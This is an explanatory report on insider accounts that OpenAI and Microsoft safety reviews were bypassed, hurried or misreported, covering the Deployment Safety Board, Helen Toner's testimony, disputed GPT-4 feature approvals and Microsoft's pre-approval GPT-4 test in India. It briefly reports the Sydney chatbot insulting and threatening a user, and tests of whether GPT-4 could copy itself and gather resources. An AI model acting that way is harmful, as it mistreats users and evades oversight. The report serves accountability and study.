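# Insider Accounts of AI Safety Reviews Being Bypassed

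## What were the safety reviews, and what counts as bypassing one?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy requiring a safety review before it releases a powerful new AI model. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and a panel looks at the results before release. Several people who worked at the company or sat on its board have said, in interviews and sworn testimony, that executives skipped such reviews, hurried them or misreported their outcome. Most of these accounts concern the years 2022 to 2024 and the GPT-4 family of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to users). OpenAI disputes parts of the accounts. Judging them requires some knowledge of who was supposed to review what, but OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have published little about this.

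### A nonprofit board over a commercial company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Tech Brew dates its change into a "capped profit" company, whose investors can earn only up to a ceiling, to Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the nonprofit owned the business, and OpenAI's articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legally binding duty. So in 2022 and 2023 the nonprofit's directors formally had the highest authority at OpenAI, and their duty to its mission came before financial returns.

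These directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, though he soon returned. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that they needed nobody's consent, not even that of an investor with billions of dollars in the company. Dismissal is a drastic measure, however, and directors can only use or threaten it over things they know about. Several of the insider accounts therefore focus on what executives told the directors and when.

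Microsoft got OpenAI's models in return for money and computers. According to a forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, which collects the terms public in 2023, Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology up to the point of "AGI", which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The two companies announced on 23 January 2023 that they were extending the partnership, and Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake after the extension at $13 billion.

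Under the licence, OpenAI could release a model in ChatGPT, and Microsoft could release it in a product of its own, such as the Bing search engine. The two versions did not have to be identical, so a review of OpenAI's might be of little use in assessing Microsoft's. Commenters under the forum post guessed, without inside knowledge, that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 and trained it further for Bing, separately from OpenAI.

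In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit entity in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-known claims centre on a panel called the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Nearly all the firm information about it comes from two documents that the companies wrote in October 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

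*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) describes "a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft" that approves decisions by either company to deploy a model above a set threshold. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, ahead of any regulation that would have required them. Together they defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability above which models need review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies then prepare a file recording how they looked for risks in the model, how they measured them and what they did about them, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The board's remit covered only deployment, so it did not decide whether to train a larger model.

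OpenAI's list of the tests it ran on GPT-4 shows what such a file might contain. Outside experts asked the model for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that it shortened research time, in some cases by several hours, but was not enough on its own to make a weapon. Security specialists found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing attacks that used them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found in preliminary experiments that they could not do so effectively.

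Journalists disagree about whose board this was. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, called it "the company's deployment safety board", and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also attributed it to OpenAI alone. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, calls it a "joint safety committee with Microsoft". The joint description is almost certainly right for the period in dispute, because both companies used it in their own documents when neither had an obvious reason to share the credit. "The company's" reads most naturally as courtroom shorthand. However, OpenAI also wrote in October 2023 that the board's role might evolve, so "the company's" could fit some later arrangement.

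It is much less clear who sat on the board. Neither company's description names its members or chair, or gives the number of seats on each side or a voting rule. The forum post still says of the arrangement that "the details are opaque", even though its author had found the official descriptions.

The trigger for a review is also vague, which matters for several of the claims. Neither description states the capability threshold. OpenAI did write that GPT-4 was "the first eligible deployment", and ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on an older model, GPT-3.5. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, the ChatGPT launch fell below the threshold and did not need the DSB's approval. For models above the threshold, Microsoft's phrase "first release or downstream deployment" leaves it unclear whether a trial with a limited group of users counts, or whether a faster, cheaper revision of an approved model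 needs a new review.

On paper, the DSB could block a release, since a body that "approves" deployments can presumably withhold approval, and a company that goes ahead anyway has broken its own procedure. What would have happened next is unknown, because the descriptions contain no penalty, no way to break a tie between the two companies and no technical lock on the model. They also omit any duty to report to the nonprofit board, so under the published procedure, the directors who could dismiss Altman had no direct channel to the panel.

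Microsoft also ran its own later review, which checked the model as part of a finished product. An allegation that a Microsoft release "had no safety review" is therefore ambiguous, because a product could in principle have passed Microsoft's review and still lacked the joint approval.

### The bodies that came later

On 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published a plan for a second panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews all reports and sends them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", according to the plan as quoted by ETV Bharat. The published account of the DSB described no such direct reporting to the board. Executives make the decisions, but the board may reverse them, as The Star reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The group's role is only advisory. OpenAI (2025),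 in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, described it as a cross-functional body that assesses risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership.

In May 2024 OpenAI's board added a Safety and Security Committee, whose first members included Altman. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could draw scrutiny, because Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, had resigned earlier that month and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of products. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can request that a release be delayed until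 certain safeguards are in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, to the committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

### Five different complaints

The insider accounts contain at least five different complaints, though people often describe them all as "skipping safety". Evidence for one complaint may not be evidence for another. The examples here are invented.

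- Nobody held a review. *A company switches its app to a new model, and the review panel never meets.*
- The review came after the release. *Customers get the model on 1 March, and the panel meets to approve it on the 20th.*
- The review was too hurried. *The panel receives a 400-page test report at six in the evening and has to vote by breakfast.*
- Someone misreported the result. *The panel asks for another month of testing, and a manager tells the sales team that it said yes.*
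- Nobody told the overseers. *A model passes every test on schedule, and the directors learn of the launch from a customer.*

Strictly speaking, a bypass is a release or attempted release without a review that policy required. It counts as a bypass whether the review never happened or came late. Later approval does not fix the problem, because the purpose of reviewing a model before release is to let someone stop the release.

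A hurried review is a different failing from a bypass. The company can show that the panel met, but people disagree about whether the meeting could have caught anything. Misreporting can happen with or without a bypass. A manager who wrongly tells engineers that the lawyers have waived a review is trying to bring about a bypass. If the manager instead exaggerates an approval to the directors after the launch, that misleads them about what has already happened. A company can also fail to tell its overseers about a launch that broke no review rule.

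Each kind of allegation needs different evidence. For a missing or late review, the release and approval dates would nearly settle the matter, provided that everyone agrees the model needed approval. An allegation of misreporting requires a record of what the panel decided and a record of what somebody said it had decided. Deciding whether a week of testing was enough requires expert judgement as well as documents.

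### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structures eventually get in the way, one response is decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure and pointing to it when asked, while doing the work independently of it. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations would also tend to avoid close inspection, since it exposes the gap between the formal structure and the work, and that their members would rely on a shared assumption of good faith.

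*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not follow the policy, as when nurses leave a hospital's hygiene checklist blank. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, sometimes at great expense, but it does little for the goal that justified it. For example, nurses might fill in the checklist faithfully while infections continue because it omits their main source. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common, because outside monitoring makes it harder to ignore a policy but does much less to ensure that the policy works.

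People commenting on OpenAI have described both forms without using these terms. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Washington Post in 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the public has no meaningful assurance that companies' internal policies are "being faithfully followed or supported by credible methods". "Faithfully followed" is about whether practice matches policy, and "supported by credible methods" is about whether the means achieve the ends. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's newest safety commitments could be a very big deal or could be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

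A company has decoupled when it continues to cite its review procedure in public while its staff routinely work around it. A single missed review does not establish decoupling, and a company that treats the miss as a breach and changes its procedure has had a lapse.

### Dates

- 2019: Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which becomes a capped-profit company.
- 2021: OpenAI and Microsoft set up the DSB's processes.
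- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT. Helen Toner, then a director, later says that the nonprofit board had no advance notice, as Techzine reports.
- Winter 2022: Altman tells the nonprofit board that the DSB has approved three enhancements to GPT-4, by Hagey's account. The same account has Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- October 2023: both companies publish descriptions of the DSB.
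- November 2023: the nonprofit board dismisses Altman, who soon returns.
- December 2023: OpenAI announces the Safety Advisory Group.
- May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o after a week of safety evaluations, and its directors form the Safety and Security Committee.
- 2024: Elon Musk, a co-founder, files the current lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft.
- April 2026: the trial opens in Oakland, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).
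- May 2026: the court sees a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about whether a new model had to go before the DSB.

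## What was OpenAI's board told about releases and safety approvals?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She said little publicly about her reasons until May 2024, when she gave a long interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had for years made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board".

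She gave four examples. The board got no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. "On multiple occasions" he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. And in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

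Only the ChatGPT example and the one about safety processes bear on safety reviews. People often conflate the two, but a launch that nobody mentioned to the board may still have passed every check. Several people support the ChatGPT claim, though it is only slightly relevant to safety review. The claim about safety processes is much more relevant but has less evidence to support it.

### The ChatGPT launch

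Toner repeated the ChatGPT claim under oath, in a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched in May 2026. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reported the same testimony.

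Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT launched, backed her up. Hayden Field, reporting alongside Lopatto, quoted Zilis as saying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication to the directors. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness. She has children with Musk, as Field and Lopatto (2026) noted in their coverage of Altman's testimony, and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. Lopatto also noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition. Still, Zilis knew firsthand whether anyone had told her about ChatGPT, and her answer agrees with what Toner had said in public two years earlier. (Her alarmed board sits a little oddly with Toner's lack of surprise, though people do complain about things they saw coming.)

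Altman sat on the board, as did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. All three presumably knew that the company was about to launch ChatGPT, so the complaint is that nobody told the outside directors, whose job was to watch the executives.

How serious the omission was depends partly on what ChatGPT was in November 2022. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI then, has pointed out that its base model, GPT-3.5, had been publicly available since March through the API, which lets outside programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI trained the model further for conversation and put it on a free chat page. Most of what a test for dangerous abilities would look for had therefore been publicly available for eight months. A careful reviewer might still have wanted to examine ChatGPT, since a free chat page reaches many people who would never write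 software to use a model. But The Atlantic reported that people inside the company thought of the release as a "low-key research preview", and an executive had some grounds for considering it minor.

The most useful evidence would be a list of what the directors heard about. If Altman regularly briefed them on products of this size, leaving out ChatGPT looks deliberate, or at least strange. If board meetings covered only finances and research plans, the omission looks more like habit, which is roughly how Toner described it. Board minutes and agendas from 2022 could settle the question.

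No known rule required Altman to warn the directors of a product launch. The DSB's published procedure did not, and GPT-3.5 probably fell below its threshold anyway. Toner was appealing to the more general principle that directors cannot oversee what they do not know about. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial, Piedmont Exedra reported. He testified that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was giving his opinion on facts they asked him to assume. He also said that a board does not manage the organisation. That helps Altman somewhat, because choosing when to launch a chat page is a management decision, though telling the board about it, preferably beforehand, takes little effort.

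The ChatGPT episode looks like a fairly well-attested failure to inform the board, but it gives no reason to think that anyone bypassed a safety review.

### The bylaw that Altman proposed in 2015

On 20 November 2015, shortly before the founders announced OpenAI, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a nonprofit then called "YC AI". Its bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, which would elect two outsiders. Musk replied within the hour, objecting to the proposed corporate structure but not mentioning the consent rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its dispute with Musk.

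It is unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted the rule. The email is only a proposal, and OpenAI published it to argue that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the beginning. There is weak evidence that the rule was never added to the bylaws. In the reports of their testimony, Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley complain that Altman did not keep the board informed, but neither cites a right to veto dangerous releases. If they had held such a right, they would probably have mentioned it, and Musk's lawyers almost certainly would have.

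Even if the rule had been adopted, it might not have applied to ChatGPT. Someone would have had to decide that a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 potentially compromised the safety of humanity, and Altman did not specify in his email who would decide. GPT-4 would more plausibly have met that standard.

Under the 2015 proposal, the directors themselves would have had to approve a dangerous release. By 2022 the DSB gave the approval, and the directors relied on Altman for news of its decisions. Toner called him the board's "main conduit to the company", so it mattered whether he described those decisions correctly.

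### The dispute over GPT-4 features

In the 2024 interview, Toner said the directors found it "basically impossible" to know how well OpenAI's safety processes were working or what might need to change. She gave no date for this example and did not name the DSB, and she said she could not share all her examples. She did not claim that OpenAI had released anything without a review.

Keach Hagey made a specific case public in 2025, in her reporting for the Wall Street Journal and her book. She drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. In her account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for documentation and found that only one of the three had approval, according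 to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's blog commentary on Hagey's article, gives the same numbers and says that Altman made the claim "explicitly".

None of these summaries names the three features or describes the documents that Toner saw. Those details would help show whether the features needed the DSB's approval, because its trigger for review was so vague. A new way for customers to adapt GPT-4 to their own purposes might need approval, for instance, while a cosmetic change to the interface would not. Altman's alleged statement is some evidence that the features did need approval, since he would have had little reason to tell the directors that the DSB had approved something it never needed to review.

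Even if Hagey's account is right in every detail, it alleges that Altman misreported the outcome of a safety review to the board, not that OpenAI bypassed the review. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so a feature without approval in December could have received it in February and launched in compliance with the rules. The alleged misreporting is still serious, because a director who hears that the panel has approved everything has no reason to ask further questions. Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for the paperwork anyway.

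There are innocent explanations too. Altman may have known that the DSB had discussed all three features and wrongly assumed that it had agreed to them. He may have said "approved" about features that he expected the panel to approve within days. Or the panel may have agreed orally to more than its paperwork showed, and Toner mistook missing records for missing approvals. The summaries of Hagey's reporting say that two features lacked approval, not just documentation, but Toner seems to have learned this from documents. The nonprofit board's minutes, for Altman's words, and the DSB's record of its decisions would help in choosing between these explanations.

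### Hagey, the New Yorker and McCauley

Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation, as quoted by thezvi, reports that an employee pulled McCauley aside as she was leaving the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, meaning a Microsoft test of GPT-4 without the required review. Altman had not mentioned it in what the article calls "many hours of briefing". The summaries of Hagey's account also say that Altman failed to tell the board about the India test, but they treat this as a separate matter. TBPN Digest says only that the test happened "around the same time" as the dispute over the features, and does not mention the employee who spoke to McCauley.

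The two versions are compatible. If both are right, the directors heard an overstated account of the DSB's approvals at one meeting and were not told there about a release that had gone ahead without DSB approval.

Hagey and the New Yorker may well have spoken to the same people, so their accounts of the late-2022 story may not be independent confirmations. The New Yorker's reporters had more than 100 interviews as well as internal documents, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. For this incident, though, only those at the meeting heard what Altman said, and Toner was the one who checked it. thezvi suspects that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was a key source for many of the allegations in Hagey's article. Murati may have known what the DSB had decided, but she would not have known from that how Altman had described it to the directors.

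The internal documents are of limited help. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so notes from his time there cannot cover a meeting in 2022, though Sutskever's might. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the documents allege that Altman "dissembles about safety requirements", but the article also says that neither set of documents contains a smoking gun. The allegation about safety requirements could equally refer to the later argument over GPT-4 Turbo.

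McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, also testified by video deposition, and the jury saw parts of it in the same week as Toner's. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had joined "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investor pressure, but that the structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She listed "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business.

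This supports Toner's general charge that Altman could not be relied on to keep the board informed, which two former directors have now made under oath. It does little to settle the dispute over the three features, which is not mentioned in Piedmont Exedra's report of McCauley's testimony or in Lopatto's coverage of Toner's. Both articles describe only what the jury saw, and the full depositions may contain more. For now, the charge about the features comes from journalists' interviews.

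### How much was an approval worth?

According to TBPN Digest, an automated summary that garbles some of the names, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were. Directors without that depth would have to take a panel's approval more or less on trust, even if Altman reported every decision perfectly. The summary says the two wanted to add an AI safety expert to the board, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked their candidates, including Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and the board stayed deadlocked for a year.

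According to Lopatto, Toner described the methods of OpenAI's safety board, almost certainly the DSB, as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This is faint praise, but it carries some weight because Toner, one of Altman's main critics, gave it under oath. She also testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe.

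It also fits with an account from outside the board. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, a member of the "red team" that OpenAI recruited to try to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release described his experience. He wrote that the project "wasn't up to par", with only about 30 participants, half of them not really engaged. He was describing the testing rather than the DSB, but a panel that relies on test results is limited by the quality of the tests.

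An informal process makes the late-2022 dispute harder to interpret. When a panel keeps loose records, people can come to describe a discussion in which nobody objected as an approval, without intending to deceive. Loose records would also make it easier for a chief executive to overstate an approval deliberately.

### What Altman and OpenAI have said in reply

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded to Toner's interview in a statement to the podcast. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quoted him as saying he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He added that an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the old board's decision to dismiss Altman "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he also said over 95 per cent of employees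 had asked for Altman's return. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner for *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* complained that Taylor had not addressed Toner's specific claims. This seems right, because the conclusion Taylor cited is about the directors' motives for the dismissal, and Toner could agree with most of it. She says the directors stopped believing Altman. An inaccurate statement about safety approvals could cause that even if every director thought GPT-4 was safe. The employees' petition shows how popular Altman was with his staff, but most of them had no way of knowing what he had told the board.

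Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, listed witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I feel badly for the misunderstandings," he said of the old board, as Field and Lopatto reported. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to DW.

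These answers are about Altman's honesty in general, not whether he told the directors that three GPT-4 features had been approved. The questioning may be partly to blame, since a few questions about one meeting in late 2022 might have produced more information. Instead, Field and Lopatto wrote, Molo spent more than ten minutes going through the people who had called Altman a liar before the judge wanted him to move on.

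The old board did not let Altman give his side of the story when it dismissed him in November 2023, according to the part of Toner's deposition that Lopatto covered. He may have given it earlier. Toner told The TED AI Show that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous sounding explanation" in any individual case, but she did not say in that interview what his explanation for the safety approvals had been.

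## Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it?

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, months before the model's public release. The company denied this in June 2024 but had admitted it by 8 August. It very probably ran the test without the DSB's approval, though the evidence for that is less direct. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI tried to stop the test and how much Altman knew about it.

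### Complaints about Sydney

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. She wrote that it "became rude" after she compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those other users got three months later. Semafor reported that another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The Microsoft representative on the forum seemed not to know what the complaints were about, and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

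The posts attracted little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and said it was in love with him. Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic, then spotted Gupta's post. That week a Microsoft spokeswoman told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft was vaguer with Futurism, saying the testing had begun "more than a year ago".

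Microsoft confirmed in early 2023 that it had tested a chatbot in India, but did not confirm which model Gupta had been talking to. The test began in late 2020, so it cannot have started with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. But Microsoft could have changed the model behind Sydney later, and it says OpenAI shared the new model with it that summer. Sydney might have run on older models for nearly two years and then on GPT-4 for a few months. The resemblance between Gupta's Sydney and Roose's is some evidence that both ran on GPT-4, though Microsoft could also have given two different models the same instructions and persona.

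Microsoft executives seem to have known little about how the test was going. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

### Kokotajlo's claim and Microsoft's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's policy staff, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. On 4 June the New York Times published an article by Roose about him and other former employees. Kokotajlo claimed, among other things, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published that June, some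 employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4. GPT-4 was apparently the first model that needed the DSB's review, so if Shaw had been right, the tests would not have needed a review.

OpenAI's reply was much less specific and did not mention India. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi quotes OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held, who told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

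On 8 August 2024, US Senator Warren and US Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft had initially denied the testing but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since "Microsoft's admission" that an early version of GPT-4 was in use in India "prior to safety approval".

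Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman in April 2026. This cannot have been the first confirmation, because Warren and Trahan had described the admission 20 months earlier. Microsoft must have reversed its position between 4 June and 8 August 2024. Warren and Trahan's footnote for the reversal cites the Times article of 4 June, so the newspaper probably added it to the online version later. Microsoft may have confirmed the test again in 2026, which would explain Madhyamam's date.

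Shaw may have made an honest mistake. Sydney was a codename that covered several models over two years, and someone who looked it up in 2024 could easily have found records of the older models. Parakhin's tweet also suggests that only some people at Microsoft knew about the test. But the mistake, if it was one, helped the company, and Microsoft corrected it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke publicly.

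Microsoft's admission is the best evidence that the test used GPT-4, because the company had access to the relevant records and the admission was embarrassing, especially after a denial. The admission does not show whether Gupta talked to GPT-4 or how many people did.

### Who knew that the approval was missing?

The DSB's members and the staff who prepared its files would know best whether it had approved the test in India. None of the people who have spoken publicly about the test is known to have been in either group.

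Kokotajlo's knowledge was probably secondhand. The phrase "some employees believed" suggests that he was repeating what colleagues had told him, and a member of the policy staff would not ordinarily have handled Microsoft's releases. He was more definite on 23 August 2024, when he and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, urged California's leaders to pass a bill regulating AI developers. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that the India deployment was premature and "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". By then Microsoft had confirmed which model it used, so the firmer wording need not reflect any new knowledge of their own.

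Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the New Yorker, "It just was kind of completely ignored," in a passage that thezvi quotes. The quotation directly follows a sentence about Microsoft releasing the model in India without completing a required review, so "it" could mean either the review requirement or the violation. Hilton could see whether people around him discussed the matter, but he might never have heard about it if OpenAI's executives complained to Microsoft in private.

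According to the New Yorker, McCauley learned of "the breach" in India from an unnamed employee. Her knowledge was secondhand, and nobody has said how the employee knew. If the employee used the word "breach" in late 2022, at least one person at OpenAI already thought the test had broken a rule, long before former employees and the company argued about it in public. But the account dates from 2026, and people may misremember a word after more than three years.

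Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is the only one of these witnesses reported to have testified about the India test in Musk's lawsuit. According to TechCrunch, she said in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it. TechCrunch did not explain how she knew. As a safety employee, she could speak with some authority about the company's procedures, but not necessarily about the DSB's decisions. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but she told the jury that the model posed no huge risk.

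These witnesses agree, but they are not independent. Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders all signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns without retaliation. Campbell's name is not on the letter, though six signatories remained anonymous. All four could have heard the India story from the same few colleagues, in which case their agreement mainly shows that the story was widely known at OpenAI.

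Microsoft's admission provides more independent support. Warren and Trahan's phrase "prior to safety approval" suggests that Microsoft conceded both using GPT-4 and lacking approval. But the company may have admitted only to using GPT-4, and the legislators may have taken the rest from Kokotajlo. Even then, the admission makes his account more credible, because he was right about the detail Microsoft had flatly denied.

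In October 2023 Microsoft wrote that it had used the joint review process for several frontier models, "including GPT-4". This doesn't conflict with the witnesses' accounts, because Microsoft didn't say when the review took place, and the India test would still have bypassed the DSB if the board approved GPT-4 afterward.

Microsoft's best defence might be that it needed no approval, since the published rule was unclear about whether a limited trial counted as a "first release". Microsoft had also been running Sydney in India since late 2020, and an engineer who put a newer model into a two-year-old test might not have thought of this as a release. But the people in the trial were members of the public, and according to Madhyamam they did not know they were using GPT-4. The rule does very little if a company can give an unreleased model to the public without that counting as a "first release".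 Several people inside OpenAI evidently thought the rule applied.

### Did OpenAI object, and did Altman know?

Madhyamam, summarising the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If this is right, someone at OpenAI knew about the plan in advance, and OpenAI looks considerably better than Microsoft at that stage. Madhyamam does not say who gave the advice, or whether they objected to the missing review or thought the model wasn't ready.

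Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of basing Bing's chatbot, which launched after the India test, on the unreleased GPT-4. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI also objected to the India test, since the two companies disagreed about using the same model within months of it. However, people recalling these events years later could have confused a warning about the Bing launch with one about India. An email to Microsoft dated autumn 2022 would settle whether OpenAI objected to the India test.

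Altman is accused of sitting through a long board meeting without mentioning the test. He could have concealed it only if he already knew about it, and the published accounts imply that he did but don't show how he found out. There are reasons to think he knew. Microsoft was OpenAI's most important partner, GPT-4 was its most important model, and the employee who approached McCauley seemed to think a director might already have heard about the breach. If OpenAI had formally advised Microsoft against the test, someone would probably have told the chief executive.

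Still, companies do fail to pass bad news upwards. If the objection came from an engineer on a call with another engineer, Altman might have learned of the test after the meeting. Madhyamam adds that nobody disclosed the test to "OpenAI's leadership at the time". "Leadership" probably means the nonprofit board, since the next sentence is about McCauley, so this doesn't show that Altman was unaware of the test.

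Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. Microsoft has since confirmed the test, so he was almost certainly wrong about at least one of them. However, nothing Microsoft has admitted would contradict a denial that Altman knowingly withheld the news from the directors.

### Why it matters that Microsoft released the model

Microsoft ran the GPT-4 test in India, so the bypass was primarily Microsoft's. Saunders and Kokotajlo listed the test among the reasons not to trust OpenAI and did not mention Microsoft in that sentence, which could lead readers to think OpenAI launched GPT-4 in India against its own rules. OpenAI's possible failings are not preventing the test, not responding firmly afterwards and not telling its nonprofit board.

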